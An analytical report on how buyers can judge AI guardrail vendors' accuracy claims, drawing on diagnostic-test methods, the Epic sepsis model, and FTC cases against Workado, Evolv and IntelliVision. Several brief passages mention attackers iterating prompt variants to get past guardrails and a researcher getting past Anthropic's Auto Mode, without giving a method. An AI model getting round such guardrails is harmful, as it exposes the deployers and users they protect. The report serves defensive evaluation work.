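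Companies with an interest in the outcome have helped NSS Labs from the start. F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported its white paper on how to test them, according to *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026). The lead partner, Keysight, sells equipment for testing networks and security products, so it gains if more companies test guardrails but has less reason to care whose guardrail scores best. NSS Labs (2026) credits Keysight with experience in building large, realistic test environments.

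Vendors know how people deploy their products, so a method written without them could repeat the CrowdStrike mistake of 2017. The main danger of involving them is that they could influence what gets measured, as they do with their own test sets. Score fixing is a lesser concern. NSS Labs' chief technology officer, Ian Foo, argues that without rigorous, repeatable tests, "security claims are just empty promises". He is right, and claims are just as empty when nobody has seen the test results.

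### What independence costs

Somebody has to pay for the attacks, the computers and the people who check the labels. Buyers would benefit most, but each would rather let another pay, so vendors provide most of the money.

SecureIQLab says that it funded its guardrail test itself and that no vendor commissioned it. It can earn money from the test afterwards, because vendors must buy marketing rights to use the results in advertisements. A vendor that comes last is unlikely to buy them, so the laboratory earns more when many products do well, even if no vendor asks it for a favour. NSS Labs also lists services for security vendors on its website.

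There is some evidence that both laboratories can still publish results that vendors would not welcome. SecureIQLab (2026) tested 12 cloud firewalls in March and published scores between 36.3% and 98.5%, with an average below 50% for defence against advanced evasion. In a recent test of seven firewalls, NSS Labs found ways to get attacks past products from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, and both companies then fixed the weaknesses. But firewall tests have an established market, and a laboratory trying to attract vendors to a new kind of test has more reason to be lenient.

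SE Labs will instead answer such suspicions by letting analysts at Forrester and Gartner, another research firm, examine the evidence behind PIVOT before publication. Its chief executive, Simon Edwards, says that security managers shouldn't have to choose "between believing SE Labs and believing the vendors". The analysts could catch a score that doesn't match the records, but they will find it harder to notice that an attack is missing because nobody thought of including it.

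MITRE has backing from the US Department of Defense, according to Poireault, but vendors still left its tests. Funding from outside the industry can free a tester from having to please vendors, but it can't make vendors take part. SecureIQLab's plan allows it to buy a product if the vendor doesn't volunteer. That works well for software anyone can order, but less well for guardrails. Vendors' terms or refusals kept commercial products out of the tests that Young and Palit and Woods ran.

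Customers have more influence here than laboratories do. A large buyer can insist on a licence that permits outside testing and publication of the results, good or bad, as a condition of the contract. If enough buyers did this, a vendor that refused every test would lose sales, and refusing would no longer be the safest choice for a company with a weak product.

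## What must a medical test show before its accuracy is believed?

Commercial laboratories are still working out how to test guardrails, but medical researchers have been evaluating diagnostic tests for much longer. They face similar pressures, since companies that sell blood tests also tend to publish their own results. Researchers usually run a diagnostic accuracy study, which compares a new test's results with the best available diagnosis in the kind of patients who will get the test in practice.

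### How a diagnostic accuracy study works

Suppose a company has developed a blood test for appendicitis. To evaluate it, researchers enrol every patient who comes to an emergency department with stomach pain until they have enough. This stops anyone from leaving out patients who are hard to diagnose.

Every patient gets both the index test, here the blood test, and the reference standard, which might be a scan and a check-up two weeks later. The staff who read the blood test and the doctors who make the diagnosis don't know each other's results. The researchers fill in the same four cells as a guardrail tester. They report the catch rate, which they call sensitivity, and specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

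Each feature of this design prevents a particular fault, and each has a counterpart in a guardrail test:

| Medical study | Fault it prevents | Guardrail counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol patients in sequence where doctors will use the test | Leaving out confusing cases | Take consecutive or randomly chosen messages from a customer's traffic |
| Make the diagnosis without seeing the new test's result | A diagnosis that leans on the test | Hide the guardrail's verdicts from the people who label the messages |
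| Read the new test without knowing the diagnosis | Nudging borderline results the right way | Fix the version and threshold before the vendor sees any labels |
| Give every patient the reference standard | Overlooking the cases that the test missed | Label the messages that the guardrail let through, too |
| Account for every patient | Dropping awkward results | Publish how many messages the tester collected, scored and removed |

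Enrolling cases in sequence is the hardest feature to copy, because attacks are rare. If 1 message in 1,000 is an attack, a tester needs about 100,000 consecutive messages to get 100 attacks. Labelling all the messages at one a minute would take nearly 1,700 hours.

Medical researchers have the same trouble with rare diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, notes in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that researchers sometimes add patients known to have the disease. It warns that these patients' results may not belong in the same total as the rest.

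A guardrail tester could likewise measure false positives on a random sample of real traffic and catch rates on a separate collection of attacks. The false-positive rate would then meet the medical standard, but the catch rate would still depend on who collected the attacks.

### The clearly sick and the clearly healthy

Spectrum bias, which can make a guardrail test too easy, arises in medicine when a study leaves out important kinds of patients. The FDA gives the example of a study that includes only very healthy people and people with severe disease, omitting the cases in between, which are usually harder to diagnose. This easily happens when researchers recruit the sick and the healthy separately instead of starting with patients whose condition is unknown, as a doctor does, according to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text from the University of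 California, San Francisco.

Most guardrail tests use this design, taking attacks from one source and harmless prompts from another. Even in their careful benchmark, Waibl and colleagues deliberately left borderline requests out of the simplest test.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* relies on two large reviews that measured how much such faults matter by comparing studies that had a particular fault with studies that didn't. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests, and Rutjes and colleagues (2006) examined 487 other studies.

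They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a test flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. The imaginary guardrail from the start of this report caught 90 attacks and missed 10, so its odds of flagging an attack are 9. It flagged 45 harmless items and passed 855, so its odds of flagging a harmless item are 1/19. Its diagnostic odds ratio is 9 ÷ (1/19), or 171.

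The reviews report how many times higher this ratio was, on average, in studies with each fault:

| Design fault | Review | Times higher (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Very sick patients and healthy controls | Rutjes | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
| Patients with the disease and a separate control group | Lijmer | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) |
| Different reference standards for positive and negative results | Lijmer | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) |
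| No description of the criteria for the test | Lijmer | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) |
| Data collected after the fact | Rutjes | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |
| Patients not enrolled in sequence | Rutjes | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
| No description of the patients | Lijmer | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) |
| Diagnosis made with knowledge of the test result | Lijmer | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) |

If a separate control group had tripled the guardrail's odds ratio, the true ratio would be 57. With the false-positive rate still at 5%, the catch rate would then be 75% instead of 90%. The ends of Lijmer's confidence interval give catch rates of 82% and 67%. Lijmer's estimates are averages for medical tests, so nobody should use them to correct a vendor's figure, but they show that a design fault can change a measured catch rate by as much as the difference between a good product and a mediocre one.

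The 4.9 is much less certain than the 3.0 because it comes from only five studies and its interval includes the possibility that the fault makes no difference. The size of the effect also varies from test to test. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a November 2026 review, removed four studies with obvious control groups from its analysis, and the test's accuracy hardly changed.

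The two rows about missing descriptions are relevant to vendors who publish a percentage and little else. Leaving out a description can't make a test more accurate, so the most likely explanation is that poorly described studies tend to have other faults too.

Only one of the 487 studies in Rutjes's review had none of the faults the team looked for. Some faults make a test look less accurate. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had already referred them for the test had odds ratios about half as high as studies that chose patients by their symptoms. A fault that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity may leave the odds ratio unchanged, so comparing odds ratios can miss it.

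### What researchers have to report

Journals and researchers responded with checklists. One is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), whose current version dates from 2015. Under STARD, researchers should define both the new test and the reference standard, show what happened to every patient, and report the full table of test results against diagnoses. Researchers often omit the table. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that analyzes the sound of children's breathing, found that many studies didn't give enough numbers to reconstruct it.

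*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends STARD to AI with 18 new or modified items, which cover the datasets, the AI system, how researchers evaluated it, and whether it treats groups of patients fairly. More than 240 people took part in agreeing on the list. One item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* is the intended use of the test and how it fits into the existing workflow. For a guardrail, that would mean stating whether it checks users' messages or an agent's actions, and who deals with referrals.

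A study can follow a reporting checklist and still be biased. A vendor could fully describe how it tested its product on bomb-making instructions and banana bread recipes, even though the two are too easy to tell apart. Reviewers therefore use a separate tool, QUADAS, to judge how far they can trust a published result. The current version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, it covers the participants, the new test, the condition the test should detect, and the analysis.

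Under QUADAS-3, reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question and then compare the real study with it. This is useful for a buyer, who might otherwise judge a vendor's test only by what the vendor chose to mention. *Quadas-3* (2026) also introduced a separate judgement for each estimate instead of one for the whole study. A guardrail test that used real customer traffic but attacks the vendor wrote itself could then be rated reliable on its false-positive rate and unreliable on its catch rate.

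### When there is no perfect reference standard

Guardrail testers often have no fully reliable way to tell who is right about a difficult prompt. The FDA's guidance deals with this situation in medicine. It dates from 2007 and isn't binding, but the agency still lists it as final. What it recommends depends on what is available:

1. If a good reference standard exists, use it on everyone.
2. If it is too expensive for that, use it on a suitable subset, such as a random sample, and correct the results for the uneven checking.
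3. If none exists, see whether experts can agree on one. They should do this independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a sample.
4. If that fails too, report how often the new test agrees with another method, and don't call the result sensitivity or specificity.

A vendor that uses a language model as its judge is usually in the fourth situation. In an earlier example, a judge that shared the guardrail's blind spots labelled 89 of 1,000 prompts as attacks, and the guardrail flagged 79 of those and nothing else. The guardrail's "positive percent agreement" with the judge is 79/89, or 88.8%. The judge agreed with all 79 flags, so agreement in the other direction is 100%. Overall agreement, which also counts the prompts the judge labelled harmless, is 99%. The guardrail actually caught 70% of attacks. The FDA therefore wants researchers to state exactly which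 calculation they made, and it discourages reporting overall agreement on its own.

The FDA also advises against rechecking only the cases where the new test and the other method disagree, a practice called discrepant resolution. In the example, a perfect reviewer would agree with the judge on all 10 disputed prompts, and the measured catch rate would stay at 88.8%. According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires checking at least some of the cases where the two methods agree.

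The guidance also offers a way to handle referrals. Some medical tests return unclear results, and the FDA warns researchers not to discard them. One option is to calculate everything twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative. For CASCADE without its language model, that would have meant publishing two catch rates, 94.77% and 0.80%.

Several other FDA recommendations would suit a guardrail test unchanged. The FDA recommends testing the final version of the product and reporting two-sided 95% confidence intervals, the number of cases left out of the analysis, and results as fractions as well as percentages. If VectorCertain had followed the last recommendation in its first release, it would also have reported its 0% false-positive rate as 0/13.

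### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to hospitals, along with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and validated the first version itself, on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation. Epic reported a ROC AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

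In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured a ROC AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the disease.

Much of the gap came from the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and counted the illness as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was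 imprecise and of little clinical use. Both figures could be correct, but hospitals buy such a model to identify patients with sepsis before doctors notice it.

One hospital might be unusual, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies of the model from 11 sites. The average ROC AUC was 0.65, and the sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's figures were also too optimistic for its models of hospital readmission and end-of-life care. But its model for spotting patients who are getting worse had a ROC AUC of 0.79 in outside studies, against 0.80 in Epic's own. A developer's figure isn't always inflated, but nobody could have known which of Epic's figures were accurate without testing the models elsewhere.

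Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022 and reported a ROC AUC between 0.83 and 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. This time the results supported Epic's figure, with values from 0.82 to 0.92. The second version performed better than the first at every site.

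The new result also has weaknesses. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. All four health systems had also tuned the model on their own patients. And the study identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures, which the model's alerts may have prompted. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates didn't change after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect from the alerts less likely.

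The model produced many false alarms at the hospitals despite its good ROC AUCs. When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The required threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Likewise, a guardrail customer who adopts the threshold from a vendor's benchmark could get very different results from the vendor's.

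The version tested also matters. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 still had the first. A salesperson could quote the 2026 results for "the Epic sepsis model" to a hospital that still runs the first version.

### COVID-19 antibody tests

In March 2020, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past COVID-19 infection, before it had reviewed them. A company had to validate its test, notify the FDA and label the test properly. The FDA allowed this because researchers urgently wanted to know how far the virus had spread, and because nobody was supposed to use an antibody test alone to diagnose a current infection. The FDA also meant to restrict the tests to qualified laboratories, some of which ran their own checks before choosing a product.

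The number of antibody tests on the market rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 at the end of April, according to the trade magazine MD+DI. Some companies falsely advertised FDA approval, and some promoted their tests for diagnosis or home use. Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute, a US government research body, started testing the products independently. According to CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories, companies or regulators later withdrew three of the first five tests the institute evaluated. Five tests are too few to estimate how many of the others were bad, especially as nobody says those five were picked at random.

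The FDA tightened its policy on antibody tests in May. The original policy had already required manufacturers to validate their tests, but now the agency would review the data. Shah and Shuren explain in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that manufacturers had to submit their validation data with a request for authorisation, generally within 10 business days. The agency also recommended minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity.

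Shuren and another senior FDA official went further the following February, writing that the March policy was "flawed" and that, with hindsight, they wouldn't have allowed the tests on the market without review. CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021) reported that the result was a lot of tests that did not work well.

A government laboratory can produce spectrum bias even if it has no wish to help the manufacturer. The FDA cautions that the positive blood samples in the government's evaluation may not have matched the range of antibody levels in real patients. If the samples' levels were unusually high, a weak test would still look sensitive.

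### From accuracy to outcomes

An accurate test doesn't necessarily make patients better off. Doctors may have no useful treatment, or the test may find disease that would never have caused trouble. Researchers have to compare what happens to people with and without the test to find out whether it helps.

A Swedish trial tested AI in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nearly 106,000 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one group, AI marked suspicious areas on each x-ray and determined whether one or two radiologists should read it. In the other, two radiologists read every x-ray without AI. Public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial.

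| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rate was significantly higher with AI, and false alarms were no more common. But the main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include cancers the radiologists had missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had planned to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did.

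Based on the figures, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80, but cancers between screenings fell by only about 11. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, that drop should have been much larger. Some of them may have grown too slowly to appear within two years, and some might never have appeared. Finding them early could still help, but a higher detection rate can't show whether it does.

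A guardrail's catch rate can likewise rise without preventing much harm, if the model would have refused the extra attacks anyway. A large company could run the equivalent trial by assigning its accounts at random to two guardrails and counting successful attacks and abandoned tasks. Every account would still have protection, just as the Swedish women screened without AI still had two radiologists. But most companies would see far too few successful attacks to tell two good products apart. Even the Swedish trial, with 106,000 women, recorded only about 175 cancers between screenings.

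### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A medical test's measured sensitivity can stay roughly accurate for years because diseases don't deliberately adapt to the test, although viruses sometimes mutate in ways that make a test miss them. An attacker, however, can try 300 variations of a prompt on one guardrail and reuse any that works, so the guardrail's catch rate can collapse as soon as one does.

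Medical testing methods work much better for measuring a guardrail's false-positive rate than its detection rate. Ordinary customers aren't trying to trigger the guardrail, so the false-positive rate on a random sample of last month's harmless messages should be a fair guide to next month's rate, unless the product or its users change.

Medical evidence takes years to produce, but guardrails can change within weeks. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published these results in January 2026. The first large outside test of Epic's second sepsis model at several health systems appeared about four years after the model went on sale. Google moved customers to a new version of its filters in September 2026 and planned to retire the old ones by December. The FDA's advice to test the final version is hard to follow when a product keeps changing. A tester could write the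 protocol once and repeat it with new cases for each release.

What counts as "harmful" also depends partly on policy. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about how to define sepsis, but they were trying to recognise the same illness. Two guardrail customers may want opposite verdicts on the same message. A company that trains security staff wants its chatbot to explain how jailbreaks work, while a toy shop has no reason to allow the question. No single reference standard could be right for both, so the same guardrail can have a different correct catch rate for each customer.

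The FDA's third option is the most useful here. Before anyone runs the test, a panel can write down which requests the guardrail should stop, and the vendor can publish those rules with the results. A toy shop could then see that the labels came from a security company's policy, and that the catch rate doesn't apply to the shop's own policy.

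## What evidence does the law require behind an accuracy claim?

In the United States, a company can sell a guardrail without first showing a regulator any evidence that it works. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, considers it deceptive to advertise a factual claim without already having good evidence for it.

### A reasonable basis before the ad runs

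Lawyers call the evidence behind an advertising claim substantiation. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025) describes objective claims as claims that can be measured or otherwise proven true or false. A catch rate is an objective claim, so a vendor that invents a 95% catch rate breaks the law even if a later test confirms the figure. The rule exists because buyers assume that a company has grounds for the numbers it publishes.

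A vendor must have whatever evidence its ad says or implies it has, so an ad that says "tests prove" a claim requires those tests. If the ad doesn't state or imply any particular support, the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. These factors call for fairly strong evidence for a guardrail on a bank's payment agent, because a missed attack could cost a customer a lot of money and a test on a few thousand emails is much cheaper than a medical trial.

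A company that had no evidence when its ad ran can't make up for that by running a test later. The FTC may still consider later results when it decides whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was good enough, or how strict an order should be.

The FTC has applied this rule to several AI products, including the three below. None is a guardrail, but each has to distinguish between two categories, and each vendor advertised how well its product did so.

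### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool that predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text. Between November 2022 and June 2024, it advertised the tool as 98% or 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% was their result on academic text, but Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. The students also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

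The 98.3% figure came from a real test, but the test used the wrong kind of text. A guardrail vendor would make the same mistake if it tested its product on one-line jailbreaks in English and advertised the result to companies whose agents read long emails in German.

The FTC was also careless with a number. Its press release gives 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general text and quotes an official who compares the tool to a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts the tool caught. If half of the test texts were AI-written, and the 74.5% overall accuracy comes from the same test, the tool correctly passed 95.8% of the human-written texts, whereas a coin toss would have passed half. Workado's claim was still much too high. The press release also calls the testing "independent". The students who did it were independent of Workado, but they were testing their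 own model.

### Evolv's "fully independent" test

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC, the company claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

Evolv's best-known evidence was a 2021 field test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. The public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. A private report, about twice as long, gave it 1.3 out of 3 for large knives. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that the scanner missed such knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be from about 22% to 63%, but even a 22% miss rate is far from detecting all weapons.

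The research firm IPVM obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes how Evolv paid for the test, drafted the scoring criteria and took the report through at least 14 versions. Evolv staff used tracked changes to delete the knife score and a statement that the scanner was "incapable of detecting every knife". The criteria also gave far more weight to things like working lights than to finding weapons, so a high average was easy to get. For example, a product with full marks on ten such items and 1.3 for knives would average 2.85.

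NCS4 replied that the tracked changes were only a way to collect feedback, that it had not edited any individual ratings, and that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities". Evolv had advertised this report as one. Evolv argued that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would show attackers how to get past it, and that customers could read the private report under a confidentiality agreement. That worry is reasonable, and the BBC also chose not to name the knives, but Evolv could have published the overall miss rate without naming them. A guardrail vendor can likewise keep its attack prompts private and still publish how many got through.

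The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the two charges, one of which was that Evolv's claims about its scanner were false or unsupported. The FTC alleged that the scanner didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and that its false-positive rate rose as high as 50% at higher settings. One school turned up the sensitivity after somebody brought in a seven-inch knife and stabbed a student. The school's false alarm rate doubled, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*.

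The other charge was that Evolv had called its tester, NCS4, "fully independent" without disclosing that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences. The FTC thus treated "independent" as a factual claim that can be false, separately from the score. Silicon UK reports that Evolv also named a British government body among its testers, but the BBC found that this body doesn't do such tests.

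Evolv disputes the allegations. In a statement quoted in NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, it argues that the FTC objected only to past marketing and "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. This reading is generous to Evolv, because the complaint concerns guns and knives that its detectors missed.

### IntelliVision's "zero" bias

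IntelliVision sold face recognition software to manufacturers, including one that built it into home security systems. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces, and could not be fooled by a photo or video. It also claimed, in presentations to trade customers, that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

This last claim would normally be hard to check, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, tests face recognition software from many companies and publishes the results. IntelliVision submitted its software in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, in December 2023 the software was not among the 100 best on one common measure, how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. Its error rates also varied with people's sex and region of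 birth.

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's "millions of faces" were images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Near-duplicate prompts inflate a guardrail's test set in the same way. The FTC also alleged that the company had no tests to support its claims about bias, and too little testing to support its promise that nobody could fool the software with a photo.

People disagree about what makes software unbiased, and Ferguson didn't want the FTC to settle the question. In a statement published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), he argued that IntelliVision needed evidence for every reasonable reading of "bias" because it could have defined the word but hadn't. Under one such reading, unbiased software has equal error rates for all groups. By the same logic, a vendor that advertises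 88% without making clear whether that is a catch rate or accuracy would need evidence for both.

### What the orders require

All three companies settled, and none admitted or denied the allegations, so no court decided whether the claims were deceptive.

| | Workado | Evolv | IntelliVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order final | August 2025 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
| Needed for future performance claims | Competent and reliable evidence | Competent and reliable evidence, considered alongside all other relevant evidence | Competent and reliable testing |
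| Records | Keep the evidence behind each claim | Keep all advertisements and proof of compliance | Document all such testing, including anything that contradicts the results |
| Customers | Notify eligible customers by email | Let some schools cancel their contracts | No requirement |

The Evolv order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), defines competent and reliable evidence as evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. This standard is harder to apply to guardrails because the profession hasn't yet agreed on a method.

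IntelliVision's record-keeping duties would suit a guardrail vendor well. The company must document the results of all its tests, not only the best one. It must also record how many images it used and how many different people appeared in them. A guardrail vendor would instead report the number of prompts and the number of distinct attacks. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado's proposed order also required the company to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

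None of the orders includes a fine. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the legal power the FTC used against Evolv doesn't allow it to recover money for past violations. Ferguson thought that even letting schools cancel was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought it went too far. The right to cancel excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had been able to judge for themselves. A company that breaks a final FTC order can be fined, and the maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation.

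The orders still appear to be in force. The FTC's case page for Evolv showed no later change in September 2026, and neither did the pages for Workado and IntelliVision in January. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. A month later, the FTC still approved the final Workado order by three votes to none. That December, it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, but it had accused Rytr of supplying a tool that could write fake reviews, not of exaggerating how well the tool worked. The agency's more relaxed approach to AI doesn't seem to have extended to unsupported accuracy claims.

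### Contracts that forbid customers to publish results

Customers could check vendors' claims themselves and publish what they find, but some software licences forbid it. The best-known dispute over such a term involved Network Associates, the company behind McAfee antivirus software, whose products came with a notice that customers needed its permission to publish reviews or benchmark results. Network Associates invoked the notice against a magazine over its poor review of the company's firewall, and New York's attorney general sued the company.

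In 2003, a New York court ordered the company to stop using the notice. The notice presented the ban on publishing benchmarks as part of certain "rules and regulations", and the court found that this could mislead customers into thinking the law itself stopped them from publishing. The court didn't rule that all such bans are invalid, so a plainly worded one might survive.

Some guardrail contracts still restrict testing, including those that kept commercial services out of Young's comparison. AWS has long been more permissive. Its general service terms let customers publish benchmarks if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test and accept that AWS may benchmark their products in return. Such disclosure is good practice anyway, but customers that also sell software may not want AWS to benchmark their products.

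### What advertising law misses

The law requires a vendor to have evidence for an accuracy claim, but not to publish it. The FTC usually asks for the evidence in private, one company at a time. It gave up industry-wide requests in 1984 because they were costly and achieved little. A buyer therefore can't tell whether an advertised figure has passed an investigation or nobody has ever asked about it.

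Cases also come years after the advertising starts. Workado's ads began about two and a half years before the FTC announced its case, and IntelliVision's about six. Guardrail vendors can replace a product several times in that period. By then, customers may also be reluctant to switch. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that schools kept Evolv's scanners after the FTC settlement.

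The law may not require any evidence for vague praise, because nobody can prove an opinion false. Workado called its tool "one of the most trusted", and the FTC quoted the phrase but brought no charge over it. The FTC did charge IntelliVision over "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market", a claim that NIST's rankings could contradict. Guardrails have no equivalent ranking yet, so a vendor that calls its product "industry-leading" runs less legal risk than one that publishes a number, even though the number is more useful to buyers.

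British rules are similar to the American ones. The advertising code requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, including claims aimed at businesses, although the body that enforces it can't issue fines. EU law lets national courts and authorities demand evidence for a factual claim in advertising once somebody challenges it. The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk AI systems declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but an ordinary guardrail usually isn't one.

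An American buyer can still use the rule on substantiation. The vendor should have had its evidence before the advertisement appeared, so it ought to be able to produce it quickly. If it needs three months to put something together, it may have advertised without a reasonable basis for the claim.

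## What evidence should a guardrail vendor have to show?

Evidence that a vendor provides promptly may still be weak, so buyers need a way to grade it. The grades and form below are this report's proposal. No regulator or standards body has adopted them, and other people could reasonably set the boundaries between grades differently.

### Five grades of evidence

| Grade | What the vendor can show | Fault it guards against | Precedent |
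|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare assertion | A figure in an advertisement | None | None |
| 2. Disclosed vendor test | A completed reporting form for a test the vendor ran itself | Hidden thresholds, labels and referrals | STARD, the medical reporting checklist |
| 3. Sealed test | Results from somebody else who ran the product on cases the vendor had never seen | Tuning the product to the test | Young's new prompts |
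| 4. Registered independent test | Results from an outside tester that announced the test beforehand, disclosed its funding and publishes every result | Burying a bad result, or calling a paid test independent | AMTSO's protocol, except that vendors can't withdraw late |
| 5. Trial on the buyer's traffic | Results on a random sample of the buyer's own messages, with random checks of what the guardrail let through | Unrepresentative cases, and misses that nobody reviews | Outside studies of Epic's sepsis models |

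A vendor can move from grade 1 to grade 2 without outside help, though it takes candour and some labelling. Its result can still be far too high, because it chose the cases. At grade 3 the vendor no longer chooses them, but it could pay for three sealed tests and publish only the best result. Public registration makes that harder, because outsiders can see that two results are missing.

To get above grade 2, a vendor also needs a test by adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to the guardrail. Even an excellent result on a sealed set can't replace this test, because the attacks in the set are fixed in advance. Anthropic's Auto Mode stopped all 720 prepared attempts in one test, but a single researcher got past it within weeks. An adaptive test doesn't produce a catch rate, so the tester should report what the attackers knew, how long they worked, and whether they got through.

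Each figure gets its own grade, just as QUADAS-3 has reviewers judge each estimate separately. A trial on a bank's own messages may contain too few attacks to measure a catch rate, so a product could have grade 5 for its false-positive rate and grade 3 for its catch rate.

A vendor must meet all of a grade's requirements to have that grade. NIST applies the same rule in its 2026 draft templates for AI documentation. The templates are voluntary, but anyone who claims to conform to them must meet their requirements.

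A buyer should insist on a higher grade when a mistake would do more harm. Grade 2 is probably enough for a chatbot that answers questions about delivery times. For an agent that can transfer money, a buyer should want grade 4 for the catch rate and grade 5 for the false-positive rate.

### A one-page reporting form

From grade 2 upwards, whoever runs the test fills in one form for each version and setting the vendor advertises. Outside laboratories use the same form as vendors. ISED, a Canadian government department, likewise looks for reporting principles that suit developers, governments and independent testers in *What information should AI evaluators share?*

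| Entry | What the tester writes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Version, setting and threshold; how and on which cases the vendor chose the threshold | One product can supply a different headline at each threshold |
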